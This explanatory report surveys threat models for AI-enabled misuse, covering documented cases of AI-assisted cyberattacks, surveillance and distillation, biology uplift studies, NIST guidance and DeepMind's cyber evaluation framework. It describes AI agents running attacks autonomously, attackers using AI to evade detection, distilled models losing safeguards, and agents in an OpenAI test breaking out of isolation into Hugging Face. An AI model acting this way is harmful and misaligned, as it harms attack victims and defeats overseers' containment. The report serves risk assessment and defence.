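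The column on tools covers a case that the seven types don't capture well. A skilled programmer can use AI once to build an attack tool, and hundreds of people can then use the tool without opening a chatbot. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. The model's refusals wouldn't stop that criminal's customers, and an analyst who counts only people with access to the model would leave them out.

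The matrix lists threats but is not a full threat model. It has no baseline, victim, estimate of harm or column for avoiding detection. Each cell still needs most of the nine components before anyone could judge how serious its threat is.

### What the documented cases support

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven harm areas. The table sorts one case from each area by AI's main type of contribution.

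| Harm area | Case | Main contribution | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | One activist attacked European political parties, media and their suppliers | Replaced a team; carried out steps autonomously | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Influence operations | A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites | Allowed more attempts at once | At least 8,913 articles, with few signs of real readers |
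| Surveillance | A consultant built a phone-monitoring system for Mali's state intelligence service | Replaced a team of engineers | Covers about 25 million SIM cards; the ban didn't stop it |
| Scams and fraud | An app studio passed off AI personas as people on dating apps | Allowed more attempts at once | Conversations with at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
| Biological misuse | A researcher drafted a grant application on how orthopoxviruses evade immunity | Made an expert's work faster | Full draft in about an hour; no claim that the researcher meant harm |
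| Conventional weapons | A cell in northern Yemen developed guidance software for rockets | Replaced software engineers | A test launch that appears to have failed |
| Distillation | Operators linked to Alibaba collected Claude's answers to train other models | None of the seven | More than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 |

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Unauthorised distillation counts as an attack on an AI system and causes no direct harm to the public. It matters to a threat model because it can change an actor's access. Anthropic found in its own research that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities but does not inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses of unauthorised distillation, so there is reason to look for outside confirmation.

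Some of the clearest cases are those in which AI replaces members of a team. The cell in Yemen had one copy of Claude write code, another do research, and a third review the first copy's work. In China, an intelligence unit that monitors religious groups shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. AI can also increase the scale of a harm without doing anything technically new, as in the surveillance cases, where a single consultant could build a system that watches a whole country.

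There is also good evidence that AI increases the number of attempts, but more attempts don't always mean more harm. The French agency's sites published in about 20 languages and attracted little visible interest. People who wrote with Claude for Russian state media reached more readers because the outlets already had an audience. Distribution seems to have been the main limit, and making text easier to produce did little to expand it.

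As evidence of speed, Anthropic reports that one criminal group went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Evidence of autonomy is growing quickly. *AI Hacking Incidents (2026)*, a public database, listed 289 reports of attacks with known or suspected AI use by 17 November 2026. The AI assisted a human in 197 of them, worked semi-autonomously in 67, and ran the attack on its own in 25. Semi-autonomous and fully autonomous attacks made up 13 of 80 reports in 2025 and 79 of 177 in 2026. The database counts only published cases, so some of the rise may reflect greater interest in them. Even in the autonomous operations that Anthropic studied, people still made the decisions that mattered most to them, such as which targets to attack and how to make money from the results.

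Attackers very often ask AI for help with avoiding detection. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) matched the activity of 832 accounts banned by Anthropic to the techniques in ATT&CK. Of these accounts, 84.4% sought help with evading defences and 69% with developing tools, mostly malware. Only 6.5% used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network, but those accounts had the highest average risk scores.

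The evidence that AI turns novices into capable attackers is weaker than the case reports suggest. Anthropic writes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, but its report has no comparison group. The activist who attacked European parties built a custom scanner and exploited a previously undocumented flaw, and may already have been quite skilled. AI's contribution is clearer in the case of an operator who spoke no Arabic and used Claude to write and translate messages in Syrian dialect, as part of an effort to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters. Without AI, the operator would have needed an interpreter. Guru and colleagues found that technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of an account's risk score, with a correlation of 0.28. The score measures how concerning an account's activity is, so it can't show how much Claude improved the person's performance.

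The evidence that AI helps experts cause harm is mixed. The strongest example is probably the Chinese-speaking group's search for flaws, which turned up more than a dozen possible ones in a month. In a case about avian influenza, Anthropic's safeguards confined a researcher to two of its weakest models, and the company judged that the models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and planning. None of the company's five biology cases shows a completed weapon. The claims that AI will let novices build biological weapons and make far worse ones possible still rest on argument.

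### How the type of contribution determines the test

If the threat is a novice who gains knowledge or skill, testers need to study people, because a model's good answers are only useful if a beginner can act on them. If the threat is a small group that can now do a large group's work, testers should compare one person with AI to a team without it, because comparing individuals with individuals would leave out the labour that the AI replaces.

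Studies with human participants are slow, but testers can sometimes do without them. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a "synergy ratio", which divides the performance of people with AI by that of people alone or the AI alone, whichever is better. Suppose people succeed at a task 10% of the time alone and 40% with AI, and the AI alone also succeeds 40% of the time. The uplift ratio, which compares people with AI to people alone, is 4, but the synergy ratio is 1 because the people added nothing to the AI's performance. Testers could reasonably check the next model on that task without participants. If people with AI had succeeded 60% of the time, the synergy ratio would be 1.5, and testing the model alone would understate the risk.

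For steps that the model carries out autonomously, the natural choice is to test the model alone. The test should give it the tools and permissions an attacker would. Testers can name the target themselves, since real attackers usually do.

AI's uplift to experts is harder to measure. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to make their studies large enough to detect the smallest uplift that matters for safety, and give as an example a success rate 5 times higher with AI than without it. An expert who already succeeds half the time can at most double that rate. Tests built on tasks that experts can already do would also miss any new abilities AI gives them. To detect those, testers need problems that experts haven't solved, such as finding unknown flaws in current software. In biology, a real attempt could itself create the danger, so testers must use safe proxy tasks that require the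 same abilities as the harmful one.

When AI makes attempts cheaper or more numerous, the useful measure is the cost of each success, including failed attempts and the time people spend checking the AI's work. In the invented example of the small firm, a trial that compared success rates would show 2% both with and without AI, and therefore no uplift, even though AI had made the crime profitable. Some attackers use stolen computing, so a cost estimate for them should use the price of stolen access instead of the list price. Help Net Security reports that criminals who broke into companies' cloud accounts to use their AI services sometimes ran up charges of more than $100,000 in a day.

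Tests of an AI agent's ability to evade detection need a defender monitoring the network. An agent that breaks into an unwatched practice network may look very capable, but the noisy tools that Google's analysts described could fail quickly if someone were monitoring the traffic. Testers should therefore record how long the agent goes unnoticed as well as whether it gets in.

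## How are threat models for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons built?

Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons are physical objects, so an actor who wants one needs more than information. Threat models for these weapons usually divide the harm pathway into four stages. In planning, the actor settles on an aim and works out what it would take. In acquisition, they obtain materials, equipment and somewhere to work. In production, they use these to make the weapon, and in delivery they get it to the people they want to harm. Some writers split a stage into several steps or name the stages differently.

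*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Ze Shen Chin, shortens the pathway to three parts: a hazard (an AI model with relevant abilities), an event (the release of an agent) and a consequence (mass injury and deaths). Chin gives all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks one shared profile, in which people cause the harm on purpose and each step leads directly to the next, but works out only the biological pathway.

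The shared profile fits some of these weapons badly. Chin rates the reach of the harm as "internalized", meaning that it falls mainly on people directly involved in the chain of activity, which seems wrong for a disease that spreads from person to person. The profile also omits the stage at which most would-be attackers fail, which is the main structural difference between the three kinds of weapon.

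### Where each pathway stops people

The table sets out the usual assumptions. They are generalisations, and a threat model for a particular actor may depart from them.

| | Biological | Chemical | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting stage | Production | Production in quantity, then delivery | Acquisition |
| What most actors lack | Practical laboratory skill | The capacity to make and handle enough | Controlled material |
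| Actor usually assumed | One person or a small group with some training | An organised group with money and premises | A state, or a group that gets material from one |
| Harm from one success | From almost none to an epidemic | Mostly limited to people near the release | Very large |
| Main room for AI | Advice and troubleshooting | Expertise and labour the group lacks | Little for most actors; more for a state programme |

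In biology, much of the relevant knowledge is public and living agents reproduce, so quantity matters less than it does in chemistry, and skill matters more. Researchers use the term "tacit knowledge" for skills that people learn through practice and find hard to write down. If a lack of tacit knowledge is what stops people, the most worrying actor is someone who already has part of it, such as a trained technician, or a beginner who could gain it quickly with help. An AI system that answers questions and spots mistakes could help either of them a great deal. The harm depends mostly on whether the agent spreads from person to person, so a single estimate for all biological attacks is of little use.

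Because a chemical does not reproduce, the harm depends on how much of it reaches people. The actor has to make, store and move enough of it without getting hurt or noticed, which is easier for a group than for an individual. In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, the cult whose biological programme failed, released a chemical agent on Tokyo commuter trains, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. In *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a *Financial Times* article published in The Irish Times, several people who work on biological risks mentioned the attack because they fear AI could make such attacks easier for similar groups. The cult was large and well funded, so the case is weaker evidence about what a lone person could do. AI might replace a missing expert in such a group, but it can't supply premises or make a dangerous substance safe to handle.

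The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the fissile material. Producing it takes an industrial programme, states guard their stocks, and international inspectors track much of it. Threat models therefore usually assume that the actor is a state, or a group that steals or receives material from one. A single successful attack would do so much harm that analysts can't dismiss the threat just because it is unlikely.

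The limiting stage determines how much AI help changes the outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 1 in 100,000 chance of obtaining nuclear material and a 20% chance of completing all the later steps. If an AI system doubles the 20%, the overall chance rises from 2 in a million to 4 in a million. Suppose another group has a suitable laboratory and a 5% chance of getting through biological production. Doubling that chance adds five percentage points. The uplift ratio is 2 in both cases, but the increase in the chance of success is thousands of times larger in the second.

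The physical limits that hinder small groups apply much less to states, which may already have the material, buildings and staff. States also have a high baseline, so AI advice may add little to what their own experts know, though it could still speed up a state with modest resources. Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive tests, Anthropic could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

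### How NIST treats chemical and biological misuse

The most detailed official guidance on how to structure these threat models is Appendix D of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), by the US standards institute NIST. The document is voluntary guidance and is in its second public draft. Appendix D applies the document's general guidance to chemical and biological misuse, but doesn't cover nuclear or radiological weapons. NIST calls a threat model for misuse a "threat profile".

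NIST separates states from non-state actors and offers three sample profiles of the latter: an organised violent group with some funding and perhaps access to facilities, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise or money. Developers can then describe each actor's scientific experience, time, ability to get materials, and ability to use AI models. Using AI models here includes getting round safeguards, retraining a model on private data and stealing its weights. NIST also mentions researchers who cause harm by accident because they lack safety training or supervision, but the rest of the appendix is mostly about deliberate misuse.

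NIST sorts its sample scenarios mainly by how the harm would spread. One covers a known agent that could start an epidemic, another covers a known chemical or non-transmissible biological agent released where many people gather, and the last covers new or enhanced agents, whether chemical or biological. Grouping chemicals with non-transmissible biological agents makes sense for estimating harm, since the number of victims in both cases depends on how many people the release reaches. It makes less sense for analyzing production, where the two kinds of weapon have different bottlenecks.

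The appendix groups bottlenecks into three kinds of barrier. Technical barriers are scientific difficulties, including tacit knowledge and gaps between disciplines. Operational barriers are practical difficulties, such as obtaining facilities, equipment, money and staff, and customer screening by suppliers. Motivational barriers include the perceived difficulty of the project and the fear of being identified. NIST expects AI models to help more with technical barriers than with operational ones, and notes that the possible harm may be limited if an actor overcomes only the technical barriers. If NIST is right, AI could make more difference in biology, where skill is scarce, than in fields where production facilities or controlled materials are scarce.

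AI could affect intent by lowering the motivational barrier. Someone who would otherwise have given up might try if a model makes a complicated project look manageable or removes the need to recruit collaborators. NIST therefore suggests that studies of uplift could measure changes in participants' confidence and motivation as well as their success.

To choose which scenarios deserve detailed work, NIST uses three factors:

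- the severity of the harm if the actor succeeds;
- the counterfactual effect, which is the risk the model adds beyond what the actor could already do;
- the likelihood that models will become able to help with the relevant barrier within the period under review.

The second factor can make a very capable actor a lower priority. A professional laboratory may be more dangerous than any beginner, but it gains little from a chatbot if it could already complete a pathway. NIST also says that detailed profiles are mainly needed when a model may extend what malicious actors can do. Otherwise, a developer can usually compare the model with similar ones already in use.

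A table at the end of the appendix groups AI capabilities by how their legitimate uses compare with their harmful ones, and guidance elsewhere in the appendix links each group to a level of access.

| Use profile | Kinds of capability | Access controls NIST gives as examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed dual-use | Bringing together scientific knowledge | Basic identity checks and monitoring |
| High-impact dual-use | Laboratory help and automation, acquisition, design | Proof of an institutional affiliation as well, with closer monitoring |
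| Predominantly harmful | Weaponisation, evading biosecurity controls | Highly restricted access and continuous monitoring |

This is convenient for a developer deciding which requests to allow, but it is less useful as a threat model because it treats each capability separately. NIST acknowledges that mapping capabilities onto the stages of a pathway may be more useful, since a developer could then see where a safeguard would help most.

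In the appendix, developers contribute what they know about their models, and government agencies contribute what they know about actors and scenarios. This division is sensible but demanding, because a small company without government contacts would have to invent the actors and scenarios itself. NIST also gives no method for weighting the factors and notes that limited historical data make the baseline hard to estimate. Most of the detailed examples come from biology, and chemical production gets little separate attention, so a developer could follow the appendix closely and still have only a rough account of how a chemical attack would fail.

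### Two studies of novices

The assumption that a lack of laboratory skill stops most people in biology can be tested, at least in part. In early 2026, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study of computer-based ("in silico") tasks by Scale AI, SecureBio and others, reached very different results.

| | Laboratory trial | Written and coding tasks |
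|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 people with little laboratory experience | 57 biology novices, 47 of them with a technical background and programming experience |
| Time | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks |
| Comparison | Internet alone, or internet with AI models | The same |
| Success | A physical result that met a fixed standard | A correct answer or working code |
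| Main result | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | Over 17% accuracy with AI, about 5% without |

Hong and colleagues tried to imitate a beginner with no other person to ask for help. They gave participants goals without instructions, and an inventory that included irrelevant supplies along with the right ones. They blocked email and messaging, and let participants read discussion forums but not post. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before random assignment. Participants could attempt a task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

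The trial was also easier than a real project. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, so they did not have to buy or set up anything. They did the steps as separate tasks, some of them simplified, and never had to combine them into one project. Of the four stages, the trial tested parts of production and skipped acquisition and delivery. Participants who succeeded had therefore shown only some of the skills needed for a dangerous project.

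So few people finished the core sequence that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. The null result is therefore much stronger evidence against the very large effect the researchers had planned for than against a modest one.

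An analyst who needs the gain for a whole sequence of steps should use the trial's estimate for the whole sequence, rather than multiply the estimate for a typical task across the steps. The trial's pooled estimate for a typical task was a gain of 1.42 times (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), which would compound to about 2.9 times over three steps. But the same statistical model estimated a gain of only 1.32 times for completing the whole core sequence (interval 0.69 to 2.35). The tasks differed, and a person who is good at one is probably more likely to be good at the next, so the steps are not independent.

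The clearest sign of uplift was in growing cells, a task that 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the others completed. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in the full sample, but met it among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also finished this task about six days earlier. Saving time could matter in a threat model where the actor has a deadline, such as when they expect the police to find them, even if the final success rate does not change.

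AI helped much more on the written tasks. Novices with AI were about three and a half times as accurate as those without. The study reports the gain as 4.16 times, but that figure is an odds ratio, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI did better than those without on seven of the eight sets of tasks. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets with an expert score, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

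The exception among the eight sets was a long virology exercise, in which novices with AI scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers had given everyone the main scientific paper on the subject, so participants mostly had to read rather than search for information. They suspect that this removed most of the AI's advantage, though they also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. If their explanation is right, AI's uplift on planning will be small for an actor who already has the key documents.

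### Why the results differ

The two studies differ mainly in what participants had to do with an answer. A novice can score full marks on a written task by copying a correct answer, but in a laboratory they have to understand the advice, carry it out by hand and notice when something has gone wrong. The age of the models does not explain the gap in results, because both studies used the leading systems of mid-2025, including several of the same models.

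The models alone often outscored the novices who used them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 0.492, while novices with AI scored 0.253. The synergy ratio described earlier is about 0.5 here, meaning the novices got roughly half of what the model could have given them. Much of the measured uplift on written tasks is the model's own ability, reduced by people who did not know when to trust it.

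The same weakness probably hurt people more in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, while beginners often can't. The AI group asked for their first supplies sooner than the internet group but asked for the correct ones about as often. People who used the models more did not do better on the cell-growing task. Over the trial, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

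On the written tasks, AI made participants more confident. Both groups were overconfident, and participants with AI who said they were completely certain were right only about 45% of the time. This matters for NIST's motivational barrier because an actor who has only planned on a computer may feel more capable than they are, and may lose some of that confidence when practical work begins. The two studies measured confidence differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

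Each result belongs in a different part of a threat model. The written-task study gives evidence about planning and about people who lack knowledge but have practical skills or can hire someone who does. The laboratory trial gives evidence about production by an isolated beginner. It would be wrong to apply the factor of 4 to a beginner's chance of making a weapon, or the trial's null result to a trained technician who needs only advice. Five people in the trial who had only the internet completed the core sequence in eight weeks, so a threat model that gives beginners no chance of succeeding at production is wrong even without AI.

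Earlier experiments show a similar split, with much less data. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares them in a table. A 2024 exercise with 15 teams and a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts both found no significant uplift. Two laboratory studies from 2025 had eight and ten participants. Anthropic's found no evidence of uplift, while the other's results favoured the AI group but were inconclusive because the study was so small. A later controlled trial reported performance 2.53 times higher with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times higher with Claude Sonnet 4. The difference between the 2024 and later non-laboratory trials may reflect better models, but the trials also used different tasks and participants.

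Neither of the two 2026 studies tested a model released that year. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because better models, specialised biology tools and more practised users could change it.

### Does laboratory skill still stop beginners?

The dispute is about how much of the difficulty of making a biological weapon comes from hands-on laboratory skill, how much comes from knowing what to do, and how fast AI is reducing each part. Nobody in the dispute claims that a beginner can make one just by following instructions on a screen.

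The argument that skill still limits beginners relies on the trial's main result and on experience of laboratory work. Participants may have preferred YouTube to any single AI model because some techniques are easier to learn by watching. *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of working scientists, found that many doubted AI could match their practical judgement, which draws on sight, touch and smell. One scientist said that AI could help plan parts of an experiment but not the whole, because that required detailed knowledge of the laboratory's layout. These doubts are opinions about AI in ordinary research, not measurements of its abilities.

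The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also describes limited tacit knowledge as still a significant barrier for non-experts. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, has called the net effect of current chatbots on biosecurity risk relatively limited, according to the Greek site enikos.gr's account of a *New York Times* analysis. He expects this could change as models designed for biological research improve.

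*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and several colleagues at SecureBio, argues that people rely too heavily on this barrier. It says "tacit knowledge" has become a loose term for any know-how, and that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so a beginner does not have to match a professional scientist. The cell-growing task in the trial supports this argument to some extent. The trial's researchers had expected the task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without one.

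Incorrect advice from the models may also explain some of the trial's failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that SecureBio and RAND reanalysed the participants' conversations and found that the mid-2025 models often gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. This agrees with the errors that Hong and colleagues recorded. The reanalysis also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. The review cites another analysis in which current models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus, but that analysis does not show a beginner following the guidance successfully.

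Written tests of tacit knowledge have the same limit. Zhang cites an OpenAI assessment from August 2025 in which the best models came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Such a test can show that a model knows what experts seldom write down, but not that someone else can put the knowledge into practice, which is what the laboratory trial measured.

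Sources on each side have ties to AI developers. SecureBio, which AI companies use as an outside evaluator, contributed to the written-task study, the reanalysis and the essay against the tacit-knowledge barrier, so these three sources are not independent of one another. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, helped fund the laboratory trial. It had a representative on the advisory board and advised on parts of the design, but had no authority over it.

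Current evidence suggests that practical skill is a real barrier but a weaker one than people often assume, and nobody has measured how far 2026 models have lowered it. If bad advice was the main problem in the trial, repeating it with newer models should show a clear rise in the number of beginners who finish the harder tasks, but if the main problem was practical, completion should stay low even when the advice is right. Until someone runs that trial, a careful threat model would use a range for the production stage and treat the 2025 result as evidence about the low end of AI's effect, not as a ceiling.

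Even a repeat would cover only part of the pathway. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at RAND, told reporters that biology can't be tested from end to end, because nobody can let a participant build a weapon. In The Irish Times, Jasper Götting of SecureBio said that even partial laboratory experiments are slow and costly, and David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that scientists have no consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology. Numerical forecasts of biological risk depend heavily on what their authors assume where evidence is missing.

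### Why nuclear threat models are rarely published

Published work on AI and weapons is mostly about biology. Chin works through a biological example, NIST's appendix covers chemical and biological misuse, and most of the uplift studies described above cover only biology. Detailed public threat models for nuclear misuse are scarce, partly because of secrecy and partly because of the structure of the threat.

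US law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, even if no official has classified it. People who know enough to write a realistic nuclear threat model usually hold security clearances and work for governments or their contractors. Anyone else who wrote one might get important points wrong or break the law by publishing accurate details.

Secrecy also makes it difficult for an AI company to test its own model, because the company may not be allowed to know the correct answers. NIST notes that information about some misuse risks, such as those from chemical and biological weapons, may be closely guarded and that developers may lack the expertise to assess these risks. The problem is at least as serious for nuclear weapons. A company that wants to know whether its model reveals sensitive information has to ask a government to check, and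 the government may not be able to explain its conclusion publicly.

A threat model can help an attacker, because a document that identifies the actor's hardest step and explains how to overcome it is close to a plan. For chemical and biological misuse, NIST suggests that organisations can publish their general method, broad types of actor and the factors they use to set priorities. It advises caution about publishing detailed scenarios, risk estimates for particular scenarios, new pathways and the steps of an attack. Facts that are harmless alone can also become sensitive when combined. The same reasoning applies to nuclear pathways, where a single success would be catastrophic and governments have had decades to build rules around the information.

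There is also less to gain from a public threat model of AI misuse for nuclear weapons. The main obstacle is getting nuclear material, which chatbots can't provide and which is controlled whether or not anyone uses AI. NIST notes that, for misuse in general, controls on physical materials may do more to determine the real risk than the AI model does. A writer with limited time can reasonably prioritize biology, where better advice might remove the main obstacle.

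This argument is weaker for states, because they may have the material or be able to produce it, and AI could save them skilled labour. The argument also assumes that the controls hold. Outsiders can check the broad structure of a nuclear threat model, including who the actor is and which stage limits them, but not whether AI has changed the later stages. When a developer says in its CBRN policy that a model adds little nuclear risk, the public usually has to trust the company and any government experts who examined the evidence.

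## How do threat models for cyberattacks differ from those for weapons?

Hardly anyone who wants a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon ever obtains one, so threat models for these weapons describe plans that have almost never succeeded. Cyberattacks, by contrast, happen every day. The attacker needs no rare material or laboratory and can be in a different country from the victim. A threat model for AI-enabled cyberattacks therefore has to estimate how AI changes a large amount of existing crime and espionage, and its writer can use records of real attacks.

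### Frequent attacks and cheap attempts

Many organisations already collect figures on cyberattacks and what they cost. In Appendix E of its guidance, which covers cyber misuse, NIST suggests that developers use such figures to estimate the baseline for each type of attack. Nobody could do the same for engineered epidemics. But figures for direct losses leave out lost customers and the money firms spend on defence, and harm to privacy or national security has no obvious price. Evidence about attackers' use of AI is patchier still. Anthropic chose the 832 banned accounts described earlier because it knew enough about them to classify their techniques, so attackers who revealed less about themselves are missing from the sample.

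Failure is also less of a setback in a cyberattack. A failed attempt to produce a weapon uses up materials and time, and it may injure the actor or attract the police. An intruder who fails to get into one company can try another the same afternoon. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success and nobody reacts to the failures, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is 64%. If the victim notices the first failure and shuts the attacker out, the chance stays at 5%. NIST similarly distinguishes tasks a model can attempt many times, such as testing an attack on a private copy of the target's software, from tasks where it must succeed the first time, such as attacking a closely watched system.

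The steps of a cyberattack can also feed back into each other, whereas an actor pursuing a weapon normally goes through acquisition, production and delivery in order. An intruder may steal a password, use it to reach another system, and find more passwords there. Anthropic described criminals who broke into a software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. A threat model that multiplies the probabilities of each step to estimate the chance of one final success would leave out most of that harm.

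Defenders can also change how likely an attack is to succeed. Once a software maker fixes a flaw, attacks that depend on it stop working on every machine whose owner installs the fix. Vaccines can protect people from a disease in a similar way, but they take much longer to develop and distribute. Attackers respond to fixes by looking for another way in, so last year's success rate may be a poor guide to next year's. For this reason, NIST advises developers to keep updating their assessments.

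Defenders also use many of the same tools as attackers, so a developer often can't tell defenders' requests from attackers', as with the fake invoices. One criminal in Anthropic's September 2026 report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the criminal had also broken into and extorted. A developer can reasonably block most requests for help with spreading a pathogen, but blocking all requests for help with finding software flaws would leave many flaws unfixed. A cyber threat model therefore has to consider how much a safeguard would hinder defenders.

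Cyberattacks usually cause financial losses, data theft or disruption, spread over many events. The total harm is therefore easier to estimate, but a few events are far worse than the rest. NIST notes that worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, caused several of the costliest cyberattacks in history. A worm spreads like an epidemic, so averages from ordinary crime such as fraud are a poor guide to how bad the next worm could be.

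### Google DeepMind's framework

Records of real attacks can help a developer choose what to test. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind did this in four stages.

Google's threat analysts catalogued more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks, and examples from this catalogue have been sorted by the seven stages of the Kill Chain. Attackers used AI to research their targets during reconnaissance, and later to pick out sensitive documents among stolen files. Most of the cases involve known hacking groups, linked to more than 20 countries, using Google's own Gemini models. Small-time criminals and people who used other companies' models may therefore be underrepresented.

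From these cases and from records of other attacks, they chose seven representative types of attack:

- phishing;
- malware, such as ransomware;
- denial of service, which overwhelms a website or network with traffic;
- man-in-the-middle attacks, in which the attacker secretly intercepts communications;
- SQL injection, which tricks a website into running commands on its database;
- zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about;
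- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page.

Rodriguez and colleagues picked types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. They compare the list to the basket of goods whose price economists track over time to measure inflation. A developer could similarly track how much each new AI model cuts the cost of the same attacks. One weakness of the comparison is that real intrusions often combine several types, as when a phishing message delivers ransomware, and the cost of the combination may not equal the cost of its parts.

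The researchers then looked for the stages of an attack that cost the most. Ten of Google's offensive security experts studied thirteen major attacks since 2010, including the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid and the WannaCry ransomware of 2017. They estimated how many days of work and how much money each stage would take a typical Google security expert without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year, and called any stage that accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost a bottleneck.

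| Stage | Cases in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 of 13 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

With these averages, an AI system that halved the cost of weaponization would make a typical attack 18% cheaper, while halving the cost of installation would save less than 2%. But the shares vary widely between attacks. The 2020 compromise of the software company SolarWinds alone accounts for much of the average share for actions on objectives, which falls to 11% without it.

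A bottleneck in this sense is a stage that takes a lot of time or money, which may not be the stage where most would-be attackers fail. Installing malicious software might take an expert an hour, but most beginners might still fail at it. The survey shows where a skilled attacker spends time and money, so it is more useful for predicting whether capable groups will attack more often than for predicting who will become capable. It also relied on a small sample of ten experts from one company, and only seven of the thirteen cases initially had two reviewers.

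In the last stage, the researchers tested whether AI could reduce the costs of the bottlenecks. They used 50 challenges from Pattern Labs (now Irregular) that require a model to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The challenges were unpublished, so models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The researchers planned to combine measures such as time saved and success rate into one "cost differential score" for each model, but the main results they reported were simply the share of challenges the model solved. Estimating the dollars saved from a solved challenge still took judgement.

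The researchers tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash in early 2025, so their results are now out of date. The model solved 11 of the 50 challenges, including 1 of the 12 hardest. It had 30 turns per challenge and could run one command per turn. It succeeded most often at avoiding detection (40%) and developing malware (30%), and least often at exploiting flaws (about 6%). It often made small typing errors in commands, fell back on generic strategies, or got stuck repeating minor variations. The researchers concluded that it could not give attackers breakthrough abilities.

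One of their criticisms has held up better than the scores. They argued that existing tests concentrated on exploiting flaws and neglected reconnaissance, evading detection and keeping access. Guru and colleagues' later study of banned accounts found that evading defences was among the most common things people wanted help with.

### How NIST treats cyber misuse

Appendix E of NIST's January 2025 draft guidance takes the same general approach to cyberattacks as its appendix on chemical and biological weapons does to those weapons, but the actors are different. NIST suggests starting with categories that security teams already use, which mainly separate hackers linked to governments from criminals who want money. Developers can divide these by sophistication, such as whether a group writes its own tools, and by aim, such as spying or sabotage. NIST also mentions people who sell access to hacked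 systems, politically motivated "hacktivists", and individuals who want to do damage.

NIST then describes three ways in which AI could increase attacks. Automation lets the same attackers make more attempts, attainment makes each attempt more likely to succeed, and accessibility lets more people attack. These correspond to three of the four quantities in the earlier risk calculation. The fourth, the harm from each successful attack, could matter a great deal for something like a worm. NIST considers such cases separately, through studies of past attacks and exercises with experts.

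For common attacks, NIST suggests scaling the baseline, because estimating the chance of each attack would be impractical. If attackers spend 20% of their time on a task that AI can now do, each attack takes 80% of the time it used to, so they can carry out 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If everything else stays the same, the yearly harm also rises by 25%, and that increase is the model's marginal risk. Numerical cyber risk models build on the same idea in much more detail.

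NIST notes that attackers probably start with the easiest victims, so each additional one may be harder to break into, and the harm would rise by less than 25%. But cheaper attacks may also attract new attackers, which would increase the harm. For rare but severe events, NIST uses a traditional formula that multiplies the impact by how much the model increases the event's likelihood.

The clearest advantage of cyber threat models over those for weapons is in testing, because a researcher can ask an AI model to break into a real program on an isolated network. NIST calls this direct measurement, and recommends giving the model tools similar to those an expert would have and considering how much computing the attacker could afford. Social engineering, or manipulating people, is harder to measure because the test has to involve people. Isolation can also fail, as when AI agents in an OpenAI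 cyber test broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

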